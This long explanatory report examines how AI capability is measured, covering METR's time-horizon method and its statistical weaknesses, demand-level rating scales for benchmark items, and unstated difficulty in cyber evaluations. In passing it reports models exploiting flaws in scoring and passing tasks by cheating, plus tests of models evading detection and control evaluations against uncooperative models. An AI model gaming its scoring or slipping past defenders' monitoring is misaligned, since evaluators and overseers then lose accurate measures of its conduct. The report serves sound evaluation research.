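Hours are much easier to interpret than an index value of 166, which is probably why the measure became well known. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*.

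### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to training a classifier or debugging a complex system. A program can score the results. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

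To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. If three people take 1, 1 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is (1 × 1 × 8)^(1/3) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 3 hours and 20 minutes.

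The model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them where necessary. Finally, a program fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is a slope that determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The program finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable. It gives each task in a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so 16 variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

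The formula has the same form as an item response theory model, with log *h* as ability and log *t* as difficulty. But the human timings fix the difficulties in advance, so the program can fit each model separately. Researchers can then compare two models that have never attempted the same task, if the human times for their tasks are comparable.

Suppose a model has a time horizon h of 2 hours and a slope β of 1, using natural logarithms. Its odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, which here is 2 hours divided by t.

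| Human time | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. In general,

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With the same *h*, a slope of 2 would give an 80% horizon of 1 hour, and a slope of 0.5 would give 7.5 minutes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). These values imply a slope of about 0.8.

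One could calculate a horizon for any other probability. For the imaginary model, the 99% horizon is 2 hours divided by 99, or about 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The 10% horizon is 18 hours, which might be more relevant for an attacker who can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

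### METR's results in November 2026

METR's most recent results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that are estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. In March 2025, METR estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

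Measuring human times for such long tasks is very expensive. Having three people attempt each of 50 forty-hour tasks would mean paying for 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years of one person's time, and some of the attempts would fail. Evaluators will therefore usually have to estimate the human time, so the scale depends more on expert opinion for long tasks than for short ones.

The meaning of a time horizon also becomes less clear as horizons grow longer. If the current doubling time continued, the horizon would go from a working week to a working month in about seven months. But most projects that take people months require them to work with others, and METR's tasks up to early 2026 were all self-contained. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) discussed a model with a three-year horizon, which might be able to do a person's three-year project independently, or only with the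 usual feedback from a manager. METR had no tasks involving repeated interaction with a person, so its results couldn't show which. Eventually there may be no finite horizon to measure, since a system that could do everything people can do would not start failing at any particular task length.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

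Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would want to use, since none of the designs was found useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

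The difference is likely due in part to how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and receives rewards for success. This works best if a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, and less well if success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Human working time doesn't measure how easily success can be checked. Someone could probably draft an evaluation in less than the work week that METR's longest solvable tasks take people, but models do worse at drafting evaluations than at those tasks.

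### How a change of tasks moved the estimates

METR's earlier results show how much a time horizon can depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, changed 53 and removed 15, mostly to get rid of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks that models could pass by cheating. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

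| Model | First suite (minutes) | Second suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to chance. Most of the new values lie within the old values' very wide margins of error. But some comparisons between models changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the first suite, and 61 times as long on the second. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 lost almost all of its lead over the March version.

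The estimated rate of progress also rose, with the doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it had been adding tasks without a strict rule for selecting them. The problem of target difficulty arises here too, because a two-hour horizon refers to two-hour tasks of the kind in the suite, and nobody has defined precisely which real tasks the suite represents.

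The second suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours, soon became too easy for the best models. METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in February 2026, and in May warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then the estimates had become very imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally.

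With so few long tasks, a handful can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks in the first suite had the lengths that mattered most for the best models of the time, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon considerably. On the second suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over 7 when METR left out the public tasks, which made up about 15% of the suite. Five AI research tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this type of work.

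The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. In a research note from March 2026, METR altered the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the program could fit these failures only with a shallow curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rose, as expected, almost doubling to over two hours.

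METR tried several other reasonable curves on the same results. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed between curves by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. The choice of curve mattered less for most models, because their horizons were further from the length of the suite's longest tasks. A version with the same slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

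### How accurate the human times are

METR calculates the time horizon as if each task's human time were exact. In its analysis, about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. For a task that truly takes two hours, about one in five timings would therefore be under 40 minutes or over six hours.

Timing more people makes the measure of a task's length more accurate. In METR's statistical model of the errors, the geometric mean time of four successful attempts is usually off by a factor of no more than about 1.6. But METR didn't have usable timings for 29% of the tasks in the second suite. An expert or researcher estimated the length of those tasks instead, and about 80% of such estimates are off by a factor of four or less.

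The estimates were concentrated among the longest tasks. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The human times were therefore least certain in the range that mattered most for the strongest models.

If the length estimates are noisy, some of the tasks listed as longest will be there only because their estimates were too high, and models that solve them will appear to have longer horizons than they do. METR's rough calculation suggests that correcting this would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. When it treated all tasks longer than eight hours as eight-hour tasks, the horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%.

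Excluding failed human attempts creates an error in the other direction. Suppose that four people try a task, two finish in two hours, and two give up after six. METR's method counts only the successes, so it records two hours, which understates how hard the task was for the group as a whole.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in November and found that including such failures raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

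An error that affects all tasks by the same factor does not change the growth rate. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests, but could not test, that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and the horizon has been growing faster than it appears.

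Measured task times also depend on who is timed, and a similar issue arose with the transcribers hired by Microsoft and IBM. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each task, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take a professional who already knows the project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

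### Tasks of the same length

A 50% chance of success is mostly an average over tasks the model consistently completes and tasks it consistently fails, rather than an even chance on each task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's original horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

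This affects estimates of what a model could do with repeated attempts. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. For GPT-5, the figure can't be much above two thirds, because the model always fails on a third of the tasks.

The same pattern appears across METR's data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the second suite. When a system attempted a task, all of its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time. If attempts were independent and a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, the figure would be about 60%. Some property of the tasks other than their length evidently makes some easy and others impossible for a given system.

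Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, also tested METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results, using item response theory, and at the same time fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty:

difficulty of a task = f(log of human time) + effect of its family + remainder

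METR's formula amounts to assuming that *f* is a straight line. The fitted curve is close to straight for most task lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

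To check that the bend was not due to chance, they fitted the curves to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Their two models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

The flat stretch may also help explain why the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions changed so much when METR changed its tasks. Both were in the range where a small change in performance moves the horizon a long way. If so, the 57% drop makes the change in performance look larger than it was.

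Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They found that METR's published values, after rescaling, are almost identical to their own estimates of the systems' general ability. The values can therefore be used to rank models on these tasks, even where the label in minutes is misleading. But the curve relating difficulty to human working time may not stay straight for longer tasks. If it were flat between a week and a month, for example, a small improvement could take a model from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon. If it were steep, real progress would barely lengthen the horizon.

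Tasks of equal length can also differ in how messy they are. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to specify. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A program can also pass every test its author wrote and still be too badly organized for a colleague to accept, and METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when scoring covers the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

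### Time horizons in other fields and in real work

METR has also estimated time horizons in fields outside its main suite. The trends were similarly exponential, but the values differed. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so the same model could have a horizon of minutes in one field and days in another.

Tasks that take people a long time are not always hard for a model. Someone answering a question about a two-hour film may spend nearly all their time watching it, so the human time mostly reflects the length of the film. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried its method on video understanding, human time correlated only weakly with success, and METR questioned whether the measure was sound there. A later study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time also predicted success poorly across a broad range of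 tasks from the labour market. One can still calculate a horizon in such a field, meaning the task length at which success falls to 50%, but it has little meaning if models do about as well on long tasks as on short ones.

Safety evaluators would most like a reliable figure for offensive cybersecurity, the skill of breaking into computer systems. METR's general horizon reflects some of this skill. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of the tasks in the decisive range of the first suite were machine learning tasks or "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. But the general horizon combines these with ordinary software tasks, so a model unusually good or bad at hacking could have a very different horizon on hacking alone.

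To measure an offensive horizon separately, an evaluator needs skilled attackers' times on attack tasks. These times are likely to vary even more than those for ordinary programming. An attack can depend on one idea, so someone who has seen the trick before may finish in ten minutes while an equally experienced colleague gives up after a day. METR's method would record ten minutes. The measured horizon would also depend on the kind of attack. Developers can train models on many exercises that a program can check, which would lengthen the horizon on similar exercises but might not help as much against a real company that monitors its network. In a defended network, an attacker may also work slowly to avoid detection, which adds human time without adding the same kind of difficulty as a longer programming task.

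The best evidence on how well time horizons carry over to real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) includes data on how its agents perform on tasks from its own researchers. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, far below the work-week horizon in METR's latest results.

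In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80% horizons and found an even larger gap. He calculates that benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Naam estimated the models' time horizons from Epoch's capabilities index rather than using METR's measurements, so any error in that conversion affects his ratios. Using an 80% success threshold also makes the gap look larger. Some requests from real employees are probably unclear or impossible, and if a model fails 15% of tasks for such reasons, it has to succeed on about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only about 59% to reach 50%. METR removes confusing and broken tasks from its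 suite, so its horizons don't include this kind of failure.

OpenAI's results also differed greatly between types of work, as Epoch's index values did between subjects. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a model after training.

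## Rating what each task demands

Human working time doesn't show whether a two-hour task needs specialist medical knowledge or only a long series of simple steps. Speech researchers described a test by several properties, such as its vocabulary size, perplexity and noise. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for language models. It rates each item on a set of written scales, most of which cover one named ability or kind of knowledge. An evaluator can assign these ratings, called demand levels, before any model has attempted the item.

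### The scales and the rater

Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The last two, atypicality and volume, describe features that make an item harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests, which matters because a model may have memorized a common item. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so this one scale nearly matches METR's entire measure of difficulty.

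Zhou and his colleagues explain volume with an exercise of ten simple additions that is correct only if every answer is right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass it only about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no more advanced than in a single addition. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

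Each scale runs from 0 to 5+ and comes with a description of every level and three example items per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the levels comparable across scales, the researchers adopted a rule of thumb:

share of people who can solve an item at level *l* ≈ 1 / 10^(l − 1)

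About one person in ten should be able to solve an item at level 2, and one in a thousand an item at level 4. The paper's second definition implies shares about a third as large, so the levels are only approximate. The researchers also want the levels to work like lengths, so that level 4 demands twice as much as level 2. It's hard to see what "twice" means when people who can solve the level 4 item are a hundred times rarer.

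GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, rated the items. For each rating, it received the description of one scale and one item, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. It rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. A person took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale, so doing all the ratings by hand would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

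Two of the rated items show how the scales separate different kinds of difficulty. One is about a 58-year-old man and comes from MedCalcBench, which tests medical calculations. The other is about a Baron Todd and comes from TimeQA, which tests reasoning about when events happened. The table gives their levels on 10 of the 18 scales.

| | Medical question | Baron Todd question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 0 |
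| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 3 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 2 |
| Attention and scanning | 2 | 3 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | 2 | 2 |

The medical question belongs to a test of calculation, but its quantitative demand is only 2. According to these ratings, a model that fails it probably lacks medical knowledge. The two questions have the same volume, so a measure based on human time alone would rate them about equally hard.

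### How well the rater agreed with people

Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on 50 items per scale. Three of them rated each item separately. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, the group discussed the item until they agreed, and otherwise the majority decided. The researchers measured agreement with an index:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

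A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people before discussion and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lowest value on any scale was 0.75, for applied sciences.

These values allow for larger errors than one might expect. On a six-level scale, two ratings a full level apart still get 0.83 when calculated with the usual sample variance. GPT-4o could therefore have reached 0.86 by being one level off on about four items in five and exactly right on the rest. Errors of one level matter a lot for a single item, since each level is meant to be ten times rarer than the one below, but they matter less for averages over hundreds of items unless they go in the same direction.

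People are also an imperfect standard. The five raters disagreed partly because some items were beyond their expertise, and in a few cases they could not explain their ratings afterwards.

### What the benchmarks measured

The ratings give each benchmark a demand profile, which shows how many of its items fall at each level of each scale. A good test of logical reasoning would have items at many levels of the logical reasoning scale and low demands on everything else. Many of the 20 benchmarks did not have this kind of profile.

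One set of questions from a civil service examination is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but a model also needs considerable skill on nearly every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression to answer them. A low score could therefore have many causes. LiveBench's reasoning test, which should cover only logical and spatial reasoning, had similar problems.

TimeQA and two other tests of reasoning about time had items at only a few levels of difficulty, so a model could improve considerably without its score changing much. Most items across the 20 benchmarks required neither an understanding of other minds nor spatial reasoning, so a high average score would be weak evidence of either ability.

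Evaluators can also use the profiles to choose items from several benchmarks. To test logical reasoning, for example, they could pick items with high logical demands and low knowledge demands, whatever the original benchmarks were called.

### From demand levels to an ability profile

Zhou and his colleagues ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the items. The models ranged from the old Babbage-002, which passed 10% of the items, to OpenAI's o1, which passed 84%.

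They calculated each model's success rate at each level from 1 to 5 on every scale. If a model fails a medical question with a quantitative demand of 2 because it lacks medical knowledge, the failure is little evidence about its quantitative skill. They therefore counted each item only on the scale or scales where its level was highest. The medical question above counts only towards applied sciences, at level 5. The Baron Todd question counts at level 3 towards attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality.

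They then fitted a falling logistic curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%, and the 18 abilities together form its ability profile. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences.

Its average score on the 3,785 items behind that figure was 62%. Repeating the hardest items 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the curve depends on the success rate at each level, not on how many items each level has. The calculation also uses only one model's results, so adding results from other models doesn't change an ability, though it can change values from item response theory.

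But the ability does change if the evaluator replaces the items at one level with others that have the same rating but are harder for a reason the scales don't cover. It also depends on an assumption about very hard items. The researchers added an imaginary data point at level 20, where they assumed every model would fail, and gave it half of the total weight in the fit. This makes little difference for a model whose success rate drops to 50% around level 3. For a model that still passes most items at level 5, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve between 5 and 20, where there are no results. Some published abilities are above 5.

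The profiles did show plausible differences between models. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. Reasoning models also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 items tested this.

### Predicting success on new items

If demand levels describe difficulty well, they should predict which items a model will pass. For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a small statistical program, called an assessor, to predict success from the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared it with two assessors that used the item's text instead. One used numerical representations of the words, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to predict success.

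They tested the assessors on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on entire benchmarks left out of it. The first number in each cell is the probability that the assessor predicts a higher chance of success for an item the model passes than for one it fails. Random guessing would score 0.5. The second number is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. Both numbers are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

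| | Demand levels | Word representations | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model distinguished passes from failures as well as the demand levels did. The demand levels were more useful on unfamiliar material, and the success rates predicted from them were much closer to the real ones. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training an assessor on the demand levels took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

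Evaluators could use such predictions to adjust scores for difficulty. After running two models on the rated collection, they could rate the items of a third test that matches the target difficulty and predict how both models would score on it. But this means predicting results on a new benchmark, where the method is weakest.

The averages also hide a difference between GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model, that matters for current models. On new benchmarks, the demand levels scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, against 0.74 for the trained Llama model. For o1, they scored 0.71 against 0.70, so they had almost no advantage. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for reasoning models mainly to a shortage of very hard items. That seems plausible, since o1 failed only 16% of the collection, but it also means these results don't show whether the method works for much stronger models on much harder tests.

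### Whether the scales are independent

An evaluator reading an ability profile will probably treat its 18 numbers as separate findings. Zhou and his colleagues found mostly low or moderate correlations between the scales. Only two were above 0.8, and both involved the scale for forming new concepts and abstractions. They argue that two scales are redundant only if nobody could write an item that is high on one and low on the other. By that standard, a high correlation may reflect which items benchmark designers happened to write.

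I don't think this settles the matter, because GPT-4o gave all the ratings. It rated items on each scale in a separate request, but an item that looks generally difficult could still get higher ratings on several scales. In another test, six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. Six scales may be enough for prediction even if all 18 are distinct, but the result is a reason not to read much into small differences between related abilities.

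A better test would use pairs of items that differ in only one demand, such as the same logic puzzle with short and long instructions. If the ratings were independent, only the rating for that demand should change. One could then check whether the models' success rates change as their ability profiles predict.

### Does the rater share the models' blind spots?

GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested. If it doesn't detect what makes an item hard, it may rate the item's demands too low, and similar models may fail the item for the same reason. Those failures would then look inexplicable given the ratings.

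GPT-4o's ratings could also have the opposite problem and reflect what is hard for GPT-4o itself. Its own results were the most predictable, at 0.88 on familiar tasks, but Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable, at 0.87, so any advantage from being the rater was small at most. The agreement with human raters is also somewhat reassuring, although people and language models could overlook the same thing.

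GPT-4o also influenced which items stayed in the collection, by flagging those whose official answer it considered surely wrong. A person reviewed 50 of these flags, agreeing with 32%, disagreeing with 6% and remaining uncertain about 62%. The researchers removed every item that got the worst score on this check or on two similar checks for subjective and ambiguous questions, which eliminated 16% of the original set. Some of these were probably sound questions that GPT-4o could not solve. If so, the filter removed some of the hardest items, which were the most needed.

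A rater can sometimes judge an item's demands without solving it, for example by recognizing graduate-level chemistry from the terms in a question. But a problem's wording can hide its difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Stating it takes only school algebra, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A rater who had never heard of it might well rate it as easy. If no person or model has solved a task, there are no results to check the rating against.

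The scales also don't distinguish between items at the top level. A hard graduate examination question and an open research problem would both be rated 5+. Zhou and his colleagues propose adding a second scale from 5 to 10+ for items that reach the top of the first, which would leave the existing ratings unchanged. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that extends the approach to propensities, still used 5+ as the highest level.

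### Later versions and safety tests

Others have since put the scales to new uses. *Scales++* (2025) used GPT-4o's ratings on 16 scales to select smaller sets of test items, so that evaluating a model costs less. *RouteAlign* (2026) uses a related idea to choose which model should handle a request. For each model, it records the success rate at each difficulty level for each ability, giving more weight to tasks that demand more of that ability. If a level has no results, it uses those from the nearest level that does. For a task harder than any the model has attempted, it would therefore use the success rate from the hardest level on record, which is likely to be too high.

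These papers reuse the scales or the general idea without checking the ratings. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) comes closer to a check. It starts from items that people had answered and estimates what share of the world's population would succeed on each. Because test-takers are rarely typical of that population, it uses a language model to adjust for differences in schooling, age, health, language and other factors, then converts the estimated shares into difficulty levels. This gives the rule of one person in ten or one in a thousand some basis in real answers, but the result still depends on a language model's estimates about people who never took the test.

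Safety evaluators would need more than the original collection offers. Zhou and his colleagues included only text questions with a clear right answer, and few of them required a model to interact with anything or adapt as it went. They also excluded items for which GPT-4o gave no usable rating, some because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them. These were less than 1% of the collection, but the share could be much larger in a test about biological weapons, so evaluators would need trusted human experts or a rater without those filters.

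The forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* nevertheless predicts that the approach will help with tests of alignment and with control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against an uncooperative model. The post is by one of the paper's secondary authors, who admits to probable bias.

Agent tasks raise a further problem, because a rater may not be able to tell from the instructions what the task demands. "Find a way into this network" is easy to understand, but a rater who sees only that sentence can't know how well the network is defended. The rater would also need a description of the network or a record of someone solving the task. The record would show only one solution, and a model might find an easier one.

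## Unstated difficulty in dangerous-capability evaluations

How hard it is to break into a network depends on its defences, what the attacker starts with and how long the attacker can keep trying. AI companies describe such conditions in the system cards they publish with new models, but separately for each test, and they omit different ones in each field. The table lists the conditions stated in the text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

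| Difficulty axis | Cybersecurity | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | none | expert scores on the tests for the lower threshold | repair times for one test, best human score for another |
| Starting help | yes | yes | yes |
| Defenders | software protections, but not whether anyone was watching | does not apply | does not apply |
| Number of attempts | for some tests | rarely | for one test |
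| Limits on time or tokens | rarely | rarely | for some tests |
| Public or private tasks | yes | yes | mostly |
| Kind of work | working attacks | written questions and predictions of laboratory results | real programming, mostly on a small scale |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and counting them is the usual way to measure how much computing a model used on a task.

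### Cybench and the fastest human team

Cybersecurity had a test with stated difficulty as early as 2024. Cybench, from a group at Stanford University, contains 40 "capture the flag" tasks from four hacking competitions. It lists each task's first solve time, which is how long the first successful team took. The times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model in the original study, solved 17.5% of the tasks. The solve times make this figure much more informative, because they show that no model without guidance solved a task that took the first team more than 11 minutes.

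A first solve time is shorter than an ordinary working time because it comes from the fastest team in a competition. A typical competent team might need an hour for a task with an 11-minute first solve time, and the first solve time tends to fall as more teams enter. METR's method averages the successful attempts, so it would give a longer time for the same task.

Cybench also had a guided version, with questions that led the model step by step towards the flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 43.9% of these questions on average and solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance, so either figure could be reported as its Cybench score. Guidance had less effect on the number of flags captured. GPT-4o captured seven with it and five without, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured six with it and seven without. These differences of one or two flags could easily be due to chance.

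Cybench has since become too easy for leading models. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved nearly every Cybench task Anthropic ran. OpenAI's September tests don't include Cybench, and OpenAI has also retired its own capture-the-flag suite as too easy. The published times still help interpret a perfect score, since they show that the hardest puzzles took the fastest team about a day. But the tasks and many solutions are online, and no defender was trying to stop the solver.

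### Starting help and defences

The newer cyber tests differ greatly in what the model receives at the start. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran the last two in this table.

| Test | What the model starts with | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | a known flaw, its description and its repair | 100% | not given |
| Sandbox Bench | source code in which it has to find a flaw | 45.5% | 4.5% |
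| FrontierCyber | real software and hardware | 38% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" tasks | the hardest seven targets | 0% | 0% |

Astra got full marks when it was given a known flaw and less than half when it had to find one. The target programs also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of describing the flaw. A tester could measure that effect by using the same programs with and without the description, much as speech laboratories in 1993 ran the same recordings with and without compensation for the microphone.

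Defences can also differ from what the tester intended. In a laboratory test on a widely used browser, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. If nobody had checked, OpenAI would have reported a success against a harder target than the one Astra had beaten.

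OpenAI doesn't mention a security team watching any of these targets. The closest test is a group of Irregular's tasks on avoiding detection, where Astra's average success rate was 52%, compared with 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 100% on simulated network attacks. These are different tasks, so the gap is only weak evidence of how much a defender would matter.

A test's difficulty depends on the quality of its defences as well as their presence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let several frontier models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, with the same detection systems as the real ones. One basic commercial alarm system flagged nothing the models did. A test with only that alarm would count as "defended" but would be hardly any harder than an undefended one.

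### Computing budgets

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Changing the budget alone can change a cyber result severalfold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on a set of capture-the-flag tasks is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

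About 8% of the tasks were solved only by attempts that used at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, and a 60% steeper trend would shorten that to about three months.

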